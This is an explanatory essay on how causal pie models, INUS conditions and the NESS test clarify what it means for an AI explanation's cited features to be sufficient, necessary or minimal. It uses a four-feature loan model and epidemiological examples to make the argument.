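# Causal Pie Models and the Faithfulness of AI Explanations

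## Stated evidence, faithfulness and three meanings of "necessary"

A causal pie is a diagram of the causes of an event. Each pie represents a set of conditions that together inevitably produce the event, and each slice represents one condition that the set needs to produce it. The same event can have several pies. For example, two people may develop the same illness through different combinations of exposures. Kenneth Rothman introduced the model to epidemiology, and the article *Unraveling Causality* notes that similar models exist in philosophy, law and psychology.

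People who ask why an artificial intelligence (AI) system gave a certain answer are also looking for a set of conditions. A model here is a program that turns an input into an output. The input consists of features, such as an applicant's income or the words of a film review, and the output might be a loan refusal or the label "positive". In most current systems, a training procedure, not a programmer, produces the rule linking input to output by fitting it to data. In a large neural network, that rule is spread over millions or billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. Researchers have therefore devised methods for explaining single outputs. Many of these methods cite some of the features as the grounds for the output, and these cited grounds are the explanation's stated evidence. Other methods cite parts inside the model or steps in a piece of written reasoning.

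No published work appears to apply Rothman's causal pie model by name to the faithfulness of AI explanations. To judge whether causal pies help to say when stated evidence is sufficient, necessary or minimal, we have to draw on separate literatures. A few works come close. In *Causes of Outcome Learning*, Rieckmann, Dworzynski and colleagues (2022) combine causal pies with a technique for explaining neural networks, but to study disease rather than to assess AI explanations. They train a network on health data and explain its risk estimates to find combinations of exposures that may cause disease. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, cite work on sufficient-component causes among the forerunners of their account of AI explanation. Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, call the nodes of an artificial neural network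 INUS conditions, a philosopher's term close in meaning to a slice of a causal pie. *Generating Decision Structures and Causal Explanations for Decision Making* (2013) uses the same term to explain why a new breakfast cereal failed.

### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

An explanation can convince people without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They give the example of a text generator, added to a model, that learns to explain outputs by imitating explanations that humans wrote. It will produce the sort of reasons a person would give, whether or not those reasons had anything to do with the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social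 Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a developer who wants to fix an error needs to know which feature led to it, and that an unfaithful explanation leads the developer to fix the wrong thing. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An unfaithful explanation that was also absurd would at least put the judge on guard.

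Asking people whether an explanation seems right will therefore not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. An improvement in users' decisions is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

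Since nobody can observe the process directly, researchers test faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, and they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. But part of the difficulty arises even in a toy model whose whole rule is known, so hidden processes and imperfect measurement cannot account for all of it.

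### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model has four yes-or-no features:

- A: low income
- B: high debt
- C: a recent missed payment
- D: a short credit history

The model refuses a loan if A and B both hold, or if C and D both hold. Otherwise it approves the loan. It refuses seven of the sixteen possible applicants, and one of those seven has all four features.

To find out what a feature contributed to that refusal, one removes it and checks the output again. The lender's model needs all four inputs, so removing one means replacing it with a reference value. Here the reference value is always the harmless one: adequate income, low debt, no recent missed payment, a long credit history. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 explanation methods that simulate removal. Some insert a neutral value such as zero, or blur part of an image. Others average over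 replacement values drawn from a distribution, and a few train a separate model for each subset of the features, so that the feature really is absent. How a feature is removed can change the answer. If the lender used the average applicant's debt as the reference value, and that average already counted as high, "removing" B would leave it in place.

The example also treats the four features as independent, which real features rarely are. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, discuss a loan model in which high expenses can lead to negative cashflow. An explanation that varies the cashflow directly hides the expenses that may have caused it. In their case study of a US food-assistance programme, ignoring such dependencies more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes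 were spurious under their model of how the features depend on each other.

If the switches are independent and the reference values are harmless, we can run two obvious tests on any set of features. We can keep only that set, or remove only that set.

| Features | Output with only these left | Output without these |
|---|---|---|
| Any one feature | Approval | Refusal |
| {A, B} or {C, D} | Refusal | Refusal |
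| {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} or {B, D} | Approval | Approval |
| Any three features | Refusal | Approval |
| All four | Refusal | Approval |

Low income and high debt together guarantee refusal, and so do the missed payment and the short history. Each pair is a minimal sufficient set, because neither feature in it is enough without the other. Removing any one feature, or even both low income and high debt, doesn't change the refusal, because the other pair is still complete. The refusal is overdetermined, which epidemiologists call redundant causation.

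"On their own" can also be defined in two ways. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) counts a set of features as sufficient only if the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) requires only that the output stay the same when the other features have neutral values. The two definitions agree for the loan rule, because a bad feature never helps an applicant. They differ when another feature can prevent a refusal. Suppose a model refuses people with low incomes unless they have a guarantor, and the neutral value is "no guarantor". Low income is then sufficient for refusal under the neutral-value definition, but not under the stricter one.

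### Was the low income necessary?

There are three different things this question could mean, and they have different answers.

"Necessary" could mean needed within a particular sufficient set. Low income (A) is necessary in this sense within the set {A, B}, because B alone does not guarantee a refusal. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* uses the word this way when it describes each slice of a pie as making a "non-redundant, necessary contribution" to its own mechanism. All four of the applicant's features are necessary in this sense.

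Calling low income necessary could also mean that it belongs to every sufficient set. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* illustrates this with an example of Rothman's. Drinking contaminated water is not enough to give someone cholera, but if it is part of every mechanism that leads to cholera, it is a necessary factor. None of the four loan features is necessary in this sense, because {A, B} and {C, D} have no member in common. Huang and colleagues reserve "necessary" for this meaning, and call a feature "relevant" if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. One of their examples is a model that outputs 1 whenever at least two of three features equal 1. When all three equal 1, any two are sufficient, so all three features are relevant and none is necessary.

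They also prove that a feature is in every sufficient set exactly when changing that feature alone can change the output. If some sufficient set leaves out a feature A, changing A leaves that set intact, so the output stays the same. If changing A alone never alters the output, the remaining features are sufficient without it, and some of them can be removed until only a minimal sufficient set is left, which will not contain A. So the everyday question "would the applicant have got the loan but for the low income?" tests only whether low income is in every sufficient set. In the overdetermined case, the answer is no for each feature.

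At least one of the four must still have had some bearing on the refusal. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues make this point with the formula "True or True", arguing that both sides matter even though changing either one alone leaves the formula true. An earlier benchmark counted a part of a formula as relevant only if it was decisive, so it would have counted neither side.

The remaining meaning applies to sets of features. A set is jointly indispensable if the model would not refuse the loan once all the features in the set were removed, so it must contain at least one member of every sufficient set. {A, C} is one example. If the applicant had an adequate income and a clean recent payment record, neither sufficient pair would be complete, and the model would approve the loan. The same is true of {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. Each of these four pairs is also a minimal contrastive set, meaning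 that changing the whole pair can alter the output while changing just one of its members cannot. Low income and the missed payment are therefore indispensable as a pair, though neither is indispensable on its own.

Strobel and colleagues search for sets much like these in trained networks, though they also allow some other features to be held at their actual values while the set changes. They found more than one set in 68.7% of their test instances. This figure doesn't measure the share of outputs that were overdetermined, because an output with only one sufficient set can have several minimal contrastive sets. If a lender refuses only when low income (A) and high debt (B) occur together, a refusal has two minimal contrastive sets, {A} and {B}, but only one sufficient set.

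### Minimal and smallest

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer members. {A, B, C} guarantees refusal but is not minimal, because {A, B} is sufficient without C. {A, B} and {C, D} are both minimal and the same size, so the current loan rule doesn't show the difference between minimal and smallest. If the model also refuses anyone with a fifth feature, E, an undischarged bankruptcy, then {E} is the smallest sufficient set for an applicant with all five features, but {A, B} is still minimal. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* shows the same difference in a diagram of five minimal pies for one disease, four with two slices and one with a single slice.

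Reporting only the smallest set can mislead. An applicant told only about the bankruptcy might clear it, apply again and be refused again. Strobel and colleagues' method for finding sets that can change the output does not stop at the smallest one. It checks candidate sets in order of size and skips any that contains a set it has already confirmed, so if it runs to the end it returns every minimal set, whatever its size.

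### What the lender's letter asserts

Suppose the lender writes to the original applicant that it refused the loan because of low income and high debt. Whether this explanation is faithful depends on what the lender means. It is accurate if the lender means that these two features together were enough for a refusal, or that neither would have been enough without the other. It is false if the lender means that the applicant would have got the loan without them, because the missed payment and the short history would still have led to a refusal. If the letter cited low income and the missed payment instead, the first claim would be false and the third would be true, yet most applicants would find the letter just as convincing. Of the six possible pairs of features, two are sufficient for refusal, and only the other four are jointly indispensable.

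The rule is completely known here, so more knowledge of the model would not help. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the problem is that a list of cited features can mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they suffice to support it, and the general demand for faithfulness does not specify which. Citing three features would satisfy both readings, but would include one that is superfluous on either reading taken alone. Bharti et al., in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, likewise find that sufficiency and necessity, each taken separately, can miss features that are important to a model. Testing whether stated evidence is faithful therefore requires first deciding whether citing it asserts that it was enough for the output, that the output depended on it, or that it contained nothing superfluous.

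## Causal pies in epidemiology

Infectious disease researchers used to reserve the word "cause" for a factor that was both necessary and sufficient for a disease. The rule did not fit every infection, but it worked well enough until epidemiologists turned to smoking and lung cancer, as Schwartz (2006) recounts in *Modern Epidemiologic Approaches to Interaction*. Smoking was strongly associated with lung cancer, but many smokers never develop the disease and some people who have never smoked do, so smoking could not be a cause under the old rule.

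Epidemiologists first loosened the rule by changing the definition of a cause. In 1957 Abraham Lilienfeld proposed calling a factor a cause if the disease becomes less common when exposure to the factor does, and MacMahon and Pugh offered a similar definition. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), who trace this history in *Educational note*, point out that both definitions deal with single causes. Rothman's 1976 paper extended the discussion to combinations of causes, and epidemiologists still use his model. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the agency's own assessments, lists it among the field's theories of causation. *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation* uses it to interpret a new measure of how exposures work together.

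### Slices and whole pies

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a specific case of disease as an event, condition or characteristic that came before it and without which, other conditions being fixed, the disease would not have occurred, or would have occurred only later. They call a whole pie a sufficient cause and each of its slices a component cause. The disease begins when the last component cause is present.

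Their everyday example is a light switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if there is also a power supply, sound wiring and a bulb that hasn't burned out. People think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change, but it is only one component among several.

The causes in a single pie can act decades apart. Rothman and Greenland describe someone whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The old injury and the ice belong to the same pie, along with the person's shoes, the missing handrail and perhaps a strong wind. Other people may break a hip through a different pie, without any head injury. Similarly, in an example from Pearce and Vandenbroucke, a younger woman's heart attack may come from a pie that includes smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man's comes from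 one that includes diabetes and high blood pressure.

Suzuki and VanderWeele, in *Mechanisms and uncertainty in randomized controlled trials*, consider it humanly impossible to identify every component, or slice, of even one sufficient cause of a disease in one person. Epidemiologists therefore usually draw one slice, often labelled U, to stand for all the components they have not specified. The loan rule from the previous section needs no such slice, because it depends only on its four features. A trained network falls somewhere in between, because its inputs are all recorded but the combinations that matter may be very hard to find.

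Like most known causes of disease, smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer. Some of the disease's causal pies don't include smoking, and those that do also include some kind of susceptibility, from genes or earlier experience.

Removing such a cause can still prevent a substantial amount of disease. If a pie needs five slices, taking away any one of them prevents the pie from causing disease. Someone who would have developed lung cancer from a pie that includes smoking will avoid it by not smoking, unless another pie is completed. The doctor who advises against smoking does not need to know which genes made the patient susceptible. Prevention is incomplete because other people will still get the disease through pies that don't include smoking.

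### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Suppose we want to know how much of a disease each cause is responsible for. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year):

| | No alcohol | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonsmokers** | 1 | 3 |
| **Smokers** | 4 | 12 |

If the differences between these rates are entirely due to smoking and alcohol, people who smoke and drink would have had a rate of 3 instead of 12 if they had not smoked. Smoking therefore accounts for 9 of every 12 cases among them, or 75%. If they had smoked but not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. Epidemiologists call these figures attributable fractions, and here they add up to 142%.

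The arithmetic is correct, and the total exceeds 100% because some cases count twice. In the simplest set of pies that fits the table, 1 of the 12 cases would have occurred without either exposure, 2 needed alcohol but not smoking, 3 needed smoking but not alcohol, and 6 needed both. Those 6 count toward both smoking's 9 cases and alcohol's 8, so removing both exposures would prevent 11 cases, not 17. This breakdown assumes that nobody completes more than one pie, and other sets of pies could produce the same four rates. The two percentages don't depend on the breakdown, because they come directly from the table.

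*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives a similar example with asbestos and smoking. Among 1,000 people with both exposures, 35 develop lung cancer. One case would have occurred without either exposure, 4 are due to asbestos alone, 9 to smoking alone, and 21 to the two together. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases (86%), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%, which the manuscript misprints as 61%). These percentages add up to 157%.

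The sum of the attributable fractions can grow without limit as the number of causes increases. If every case of some disease came from the same pie with ten slices, removing any one slice would prevent every case. Each slice would have an attributable fraction of 100%, and the ten fractions would sum to 1,000%.

In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in an unpublished paper that occupational exposures might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that much less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because a case of cancer can be due to both asbestos and smoking. Many scientists thought the 40% figure was too high, and they could still have been right for other reasons.

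A related mistake is to assume that the fractions of disease attributed to two broad categories, such as genes and environment, must add up to 100%. In 1960 the pathologist John Higginson made a widely publicised estimate that up to 90% of cancer had environmental causes. Rothman and Greenland reply that if "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, 90% was an underestimate, because every sufficient cause of every disease includes something nongenetic. They argue that every disease is also 100% inherited, and so is death by lightning, since inherited traits affect who is outdoors in a storm and who takes shelter. The claim is defensible, but it also shows that we learn little from an attributable fraction when the category is this broad, since nobody could plan a prevention programme around the fact that all disease is environmental.

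### Yellow shanks

An example that goes back to the biologist Lancelot Hogben's *Nature and Nurture* (1933) suggests that there is no single correct way to divide each case between its causes to avoid the double counting. Certain strains of fowl develop yellow shanks, or lower legs, if they eat yellow corn. A bird needs both the right genes and the corn.

Suppose one farmer keeps several strains of poultry and feeds them all yellow corn. Only one strain gets yellow shanks, so the farmer concludes that the trait is genetic. A second farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white corn. Only the birds on yellow corn get yellow shanks, so this farmer concludes that the trait depends on diet. Each is right about what makes the difference in their own flock, but the birds' biology is the same on both farms. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is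 no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and environment.

The farmers can use a percentage to describe how much of the variation in leg color within a flock is associated with differences in genes. It is 100% on the first farm and 0% on the second. *R. A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the origin(s) of genotype-environment interaction* (2008) distinguishes two early concepts of gene-environment interaction, one of which Fisher, a founder of population genetics, introduced while trying to partition variation in this way. Neither percentage measures what share of one bird's yellow legs is due to its genes. We could adopt a rule for dividing the credit. Shapley values, for example, average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, which gives each of two indispensable factors half the credit. But another rule could give all the credit to whichever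 factor came last, and no further study of the bird would show which rule was right.

### Why the same cause can look strong or weak

Epidemiologists usually measure a cause's strength by how much more common the disease becomes when people are exposed to the cause. A cause can produce disease only in people who have the other slices of its pie, so its measured strength depends on how many people have those slices.

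A disease might have a single causal pie with two slices, a rare gene and a common diet. If 5% of people have the gene, 90% eat the diet, and the two are independent, then 90% of people with the gene get the disease, as do 5% of people who eat the diet. Nobody who lacks the gene or doesn't eat the diet gets it. The gene therefore raises the risk by 90 percentage points and the diet by 5, which makes the gene look eighteen times as powerful, even though every case requires both. If 90% of people had the gene and 5% ate the diet, the two figures would swap, but the mechanism would be the same.

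Phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited condition, follows this pattern. It can cause severe intellectual disability, but only in people who also eat a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. Almost everyone eats such a diet and few people have the relevant gene variants, so nearly all the variation in who gets the disease is genetic. Doctors nevertheless prevent the disability by changing the diet, because changing the genes is not currently practical. Pearce and Vandenbroucke use PKU to show that a factor can explain almost none of the variation in a population and still be the best place to intervene.

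Geneticists say that a gene has "reduced penetrance" when only some of its carriers develop the disease. Schwartz argues that, on the pie model, penetrance reflects how common the gene's causal partners are and is not a property of the gene itself. How often most other causes produce disease also depends on their partners. A randomized trial measures a treatment's average effect among people with a particular mix of other component causes, and Suzuki and VanderWeele warn that the average will differ in a population with a different mix. They think researchers should therefore be cautious about assuming that an effect will be the same size in another population.

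### When people complete more than one pie

So far each case has come from one pie, but a person can complete two or more, as the loan applicant with all four features did. In *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, Nicolle Gatto and Ulka Campbell use "redundant causation" to cover both overdetermination, in which two pies are complete at once, and preemption, in which one pie produces the disease before the other is complete. Either way, the person would have become ill even without one of the pies.

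Some redundancy always occurs by chance when a disease has more than one pie. Suppose one pie consists of the exposure under study and a condition U1, and a second consists of U2 and U3. If each U condition occurs independently in 40% of people, 6.4% of exposed people will complete both pies (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the prevalence of U2 rises to 60%, 9.6% will. Redundancy is more common when pies share slices. If the second pie instead consisted of U1 and U4, each occurring independently in 40% of people, 16% of exposed people would complete both.

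Redundancy can hide a cause because studies usually compare how many exposed and unexposed people have become ill by some end date. An exposed person may get the disease in year 4 from a pie that includes the exposure, while an otherwise identical unexposed person gets it in year 8 from another pie. In a 12-year study, both count as cases, so the exposure appears to have made no difference to them.

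Gatto and Campbell distinguish two kinds of cases. An etiologic case is someone whose disease came from a pie that included the exposure. An excess case is an etiologic case who would not have had the disease by the end of the study without the exposure. An etiologic case who later completes a second pie that doesn't include the exposure is therefore not an excess case.

Their example is an imaginary study of liver cancer with two pies. One contains a gene deletion, exposure to aflatoxin (a mould poison found in food) and some unspecified conditions. The other contains hepatitis C, alcohol and different unspecified conditions. A researcher follows 100 people with the deletion and 100 who are identical except that they lack it. After 12 years, five people with the deletion have liver cancer:

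| Person | Pie that caused the cancer | Other pie completed later? | Would have had cancer by year 12 without the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deletion | No | No |
| 2 | Hepatitis C | No | Yes |
| 3 | Deletion | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Hepatitis C | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Deletion | No | No |

The deletion was a cause of cancer in persons 1, 3 and 5. But three people without the deletion, the counterparts of persons 2, 3 and 4, also have cancer by year 12, so the researcher finds a risk ratio of 5 to 3, or about 1.7. If she had compared each pair when the person with the deletion fell ill, only the counterparts of persons 2 and 4 would have had cancer, and the ratio would have been 5 to 2, or 2.5.

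Let *e* be the proportion of exposed people who got the disease from a pie that included the exposure, and *o* the proportion who got it from some other pie. Let *r* be the part of *e* who would later have got it from another pie. The full effect of the exposure is (*e* + *o*)/*o*, but the measured effect is (*e* + *o*)/(*o* + *r*). As *r* grows, the measured effect shrinks while the full effect stays the same. If person 1 had also completed the second pie, the measured ratio would have been 5 to 4, or 1.25. If person 5 had done so as well, the ratio would have been 5 to 5, showing no effect on the 12-year risk even though the gene deletion had caused three of the five cancers.

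The researcher made no mistake, and the two groups were perfectly comparable. A randomized trial would have the same problem. Counting cases per person-year takes some account of when people fall ill, but in the example it still gives a ratio of about 1.7. Matching would work only if researchers could match people on every cause of the disease, known and unknown, and on when they acquired each one. They would also have to drop each unexposed person from the comparison as soon as their exposed counterpart fell ill.

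Overlooking a cause because of redundancy could lead to a failed intervention. Gatto and Campbell imagine a population that eats food contaminated with aflatoxin in childhood and is exposed to hepatitis C and alcohol only later. Most liver cancers come from the causal pie that includes aflatoxin, but redundancy leads researchers to dismiss aflatoxin as unimportant. They later identify alcohol as a cause and campaign against drinking, but nearly as many people get liver cancer as before.

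### Do we need pies to say this?

In *How many are affected?*, the epidemiologist Charles Poole (2010) wonders whether the problem can be described more simply, with no explanation deeper than potential outcomes, meaning what happens to a person with the deletion and what would happen without it. He considers person 3, who got cancer at the end of year 4 and would otherwise have got it at the end of year 8. The deletion brought her cancer forward by four years. This increased her 6-year risk but did not change her 2-year or 12-year risk, so whether her case counts as redundant depends on when the investigator chose to stop the study.

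He also objects that nobody in the study dies during the 12 years, which is unrealistic for 200 adults. More seriously, he finds a contradiction in the case of person 3. She supposedly completed two sufficient causes at different times, and since a sufficient cause inevitably produces the disease, she should have got liver cancer twice. She got it only once, so he argues that some slice of the second pie must have been missing.

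Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010), in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, defend their simplifications as either possible in reality or irrelevant to the argument. They mainly reply that potential outcomes show the gap between the etiologic and excess effects but not what produces it. Pies show that redundancy is inevitable and that it grows when slices become more common or when pies share them. They add that methodologists often assume there is no redundancy, an assumption that cannot hold and sometimes changes the conclusion.

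In part, the two sides are answering different questions. Poole's description of person 3 fully describes what the deletion did to her. It doesn't explain why she would have fallen ill in year 8, or how many people like her we should expect in another population, and pies help with both. *Unraveling Causality* calls the pie model "finer" for a related reason. A pie may need the exposure, need its absence, or need neither. A person may be susceptible to any combination of these three kinds, which makes eight possibilities. But if we ask only whether the person would become ill with the exposure and without it, there are four possible answers, and five of the eight combinations give the same one, "ill either way". For example, this group includes both people who are susceptible only to the third kind and people who are susceptible to the first and third.

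Data rarely reveal the finer description. In the liver cancer study, the people with the deletion lost 20 years of cancer-free life in total. As Poole points out, the deletion could have taken an average of four years from five people, five years from four, or 6.7 years from three, and the study's totals would be the same. *Unraveling Causality* likewise notes that researchers generally cannot work out from epidemiological data what fraction of cases an exposure caused. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* accordingly describes the pie model as more useful for clarifying concepts than for drawing inferences from data.

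### Percentages and lists of complete sets

These epidemiologists weren't writing about AI explanations, but the difference between a percentage of credit and a list of pies also applies to the loan rule. The lender refuses anyone who has both low income and high debt, or both a recent missed payment and a short credit history. Poole's contradiction doesn't arise here, because an applicant with both pairs is still refused only once.

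If all sixteen possible kinds of applicant are equally common, the lender refuses seven of them. Giving everyone an adequate income would turn three of those seven refusals into approvals, so low income has an attributable fraction of 43%. The other three features each have the same attributable fraction, and the four add up to 171%. If most applicants instead have both a missed payment and a short history, low income's attributable fraction falls towards zero even though the lender's rule hasn't changed, because most of the people refused would be refused whatever their income.

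An explanation that attributes 43% of refusals to low income therefore describes the rule as applied to a particular group of applicants. The figure is the share of refusals that would disappear if no applicant had a low income. An applicant with all four features needs the list of complete pairs instead, because it shows that she has to change at least one feature in both pairs to get the loan.

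## INUS conditions, the NESS test and actual causes

The philosopher J. L. Mackie published a very similar account of causes in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), eleven years before Rothman's paper. Epidemiologists mostly compare groups of people, but Mackie wanted to know what we mean when we say that one thing caused another on a particular occasion. Philosophers call this actual causation. A lender makes such a claim when it tells an applicant why it refused her loan.

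### The short circuit

In Mackie's example, experts investigate a house fire and conclude that a short circuit caused it. They don't mean that the short circuit was necessary for a fire, since someone could have knocked over an oil stove instead. They also don't mean that it was sufficient, since it would not have started a fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

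On Mackie's account, they mean that the short circuit was part of a combination that was sufficient. Let A be the short circuit, B the flammable material and C the absence of a sprinkler. (These letters have nothing to do with the features of the loan rule.) ABC guarantees a fire, and no part of it is superfluous. Other combinations, such as DEF or GHI, would also guarantee one. If the list covers every way a fire can start, the house catches fire exactly when "ABC or DEF or GHI or ..." is true. Mackie calls A an INUS condition, after four words in its definition:

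- **Insufficient:** the short circuit could not have started the fire by itself.
- **Necessary:** the rest of ABC would not have started the fire without the short circuit.
- **Unnecessary:** ABC was not the only combination that could have started a fire.
- **Sufficient:** ABC as a whole guaranteed a fire.

In causal pie terms, ABC is a pie and A is a slice. Mackie thinks "nonredundant" is more accurate than "necessary", because something else might have filled the same place in the set.

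The experts can know that the short circuit was an INUS condition without being able to write out the formula. They may not know how many other combinations could start a fire, or exactly what else this one required. Mackie calls such knowledge "gappy" and thinks much of what we know about causes is like this.

An ordinary experiment can show that a factor A belongs to a sufficient condition for an effect. Suppose two situations are alike in every relevant respect except that A is present in only one, and the effect occurs only there. If the effect always has some sufficient condition, A must be part of one. But Mackie points out that the comparison doesn't show that the factors common to both situations are irrelevant. Similarly, a feature can matter even if removing it leaves a model's output unchanged, as in the loan example.

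### What else Mackie requires

A short circuit can be an INUS condition for fire even in a house where no short circuit has ever happened. To say that A caused this particular fire, Mackie therefore also requires that A and the rest of its sufficient set occurred, and that every sufficient set without A was incomplete. If a burning oil stove had also been enough to start the fire at that moment, the experts could not say that the short circuit caused it.

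A can count as a cause even when two sufficient sets are complete at once, if it belongs to both. Mackie's example is a cricket team whose wicket-keeper, also a good batsman, gets injured during a match. He can't bat, and his substitute drops an important catch. Either would have been enough to lose the match, but the injury led to both, so we can say that it caused the defeat.

The loan applicant with all four features differs because her two complete sets have no member in common. Each feature is an INUS condition of refusal, but none meets Mackie's requirements for having caused her refusal. Mackie accepts a similar result for a man whose heart is pierced by two bullets at the same moment. He argues that we would hesitate to say of either bullet that it caused the death, and that our ordinary concept of a cause doesn't settle such cases. We are free to adopt a rule for them.

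What counts as a cause also depends on what we take for granted. Suppose a man develops skin cancer. If we ask why he has it now and didn't before, the answer may be that he was near a source of radiation. If we ask why he has it when other men near the same source don't, the radiation can't be the answer, because they all had the same exposure. Mackie calls the background to such a question its causal field. The field is this man's life in the first case and the group of exposed men in the second.

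The same applies to a loan refusal. "Why did the lender refuse her this year, when it approved her last year?" and "Why did it refuse her, when it approved other people on low incomes?" are different questions, and low income can't answer the second. The field also keeps the list of conditions from being endless. A sufficient condition for the fire doesn't have to mention that the Earth survived until that evening, and one for a refusal doesn't have to mention that the lender's computer was working.

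### The NESS test

Overdetermination is a practical problem for lawyers because courts commonly use the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. If two people independently do enough to cause the same injury, neither person's act passes the test. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed an alternative in 1959, and Richard Wright developed it from 1985 onwards. Under Wright's NESS test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result.

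The applicant's low income is a cause under the NESS test. She has both low income and high debt, which together guarantee refusal, and high debt alone does not. By the same reasoning, her other three features are also causes. None of the four passes the but-for test, because the refusal is overdetermined.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) explains the difference using Wright's terms. The but-for test requires "strong" necessity, which means the result would not have occurred without the cause. The NESS test requires only "weak" necessity, which means the cause was needed for one set of conditions to be sufficient, whatever other sufficient sets there were. Wright therefore has no equivalent of Mackie's requirement that rival sets be incomplete. The NESS test still excludes irrelevant features. If the applicant had also moved house recently, we could add that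 fact to either pair, but the pair would be sufficient without it.

The result is less clear when a feature can take more than two values. Wright discusses two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent into the same water, where 14 units are enough to cause an injury. The first defendant is clearly a cause. Halpern (2018) argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that whether the second is also a cause depends on what the first could have done. The second defendant's 13 units were never decisive if the first could discharge only 15 units or nothing, but if the first could have discharged 4, the 13 would have made the difference between injury and no injury. Someone explaining a loan model must likewise decide which incomes and debts count as possible.

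### Suzy and Billy

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. Nearly everyone says that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. The but-for test wrongly rules out Suzy's throw as a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it.

This is a case of preemption, because Suzy's throw cut off Billy's. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses preemption and overdetermination as the basic test cases for a new explanation method.

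Suzy's throw passes the NESS test. It is harder to explain why Billy's doesn't, since an accurate throw at a bottle looks sufficient to break it. Halpern makes this point with a version of an example from Wright. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, and Pamela drinks it. Before the poison can take effect, David shoots Pamela, killing her instantly. But Claire did poison the tea and Pamela did drink it, and together these events seem sufficient for her death.

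Wright answers that the poison could have killed Pamela only if she was still alive when it took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern agrees that this matters but doesn't see how it helps the NESS test. Once Pamela has drunk the tea, either she is alive when the poison takes effect and it kills her, or she is already dead. She ends up dead either way, so the tea was sufficient for her death without the extra condition. If we do add conditions, it is hard to know where to stop. Perhaps we should also add that Pamela was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote. Halpern concludes that the NESS test badly needs a definition of "sufficient".

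### Strevens's defence of Mackie

Mackie had trouble with preemption. In an example he discussed in 1965, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent other members. Mackie held then that Smith and Jones's actions caused the crime, but according to Strevens's *Mackie Remixed* (2007), Mackie denied this in a 1974 book. Strevens thinks he didn't need to, because the INUS analysis handles preemption well in its simplest form, in which a cause is a non-redundant part of some sufficient set whose members are all true. This version drops Mackie's requirement about rival sets and is very close to the NESS test.

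In Strevens's example, a prince throws a cannonball at a jar and breaks it. The sultan's mother was ready to throw her own cannonball if he missed. The prince's throw, the position of the jar, the absence of any obstacle and the relevant laws of physics form a set that is sufficient for the jar to break. Without the throw, the rest of the set doesn't guarantee that the jar breaks, so the throw is a cause. The throw would be redundant in a larger set that included the mother's plan, but it only has to be necessary in one sufficient set to count as a cause.

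When Strevens removes a condition from a list, he stops mentioning it and leaves open whether it was true, rather than supposing that it was false. This matches the stricter definition of a sufficient set of features, not the one that relies on neutral values.

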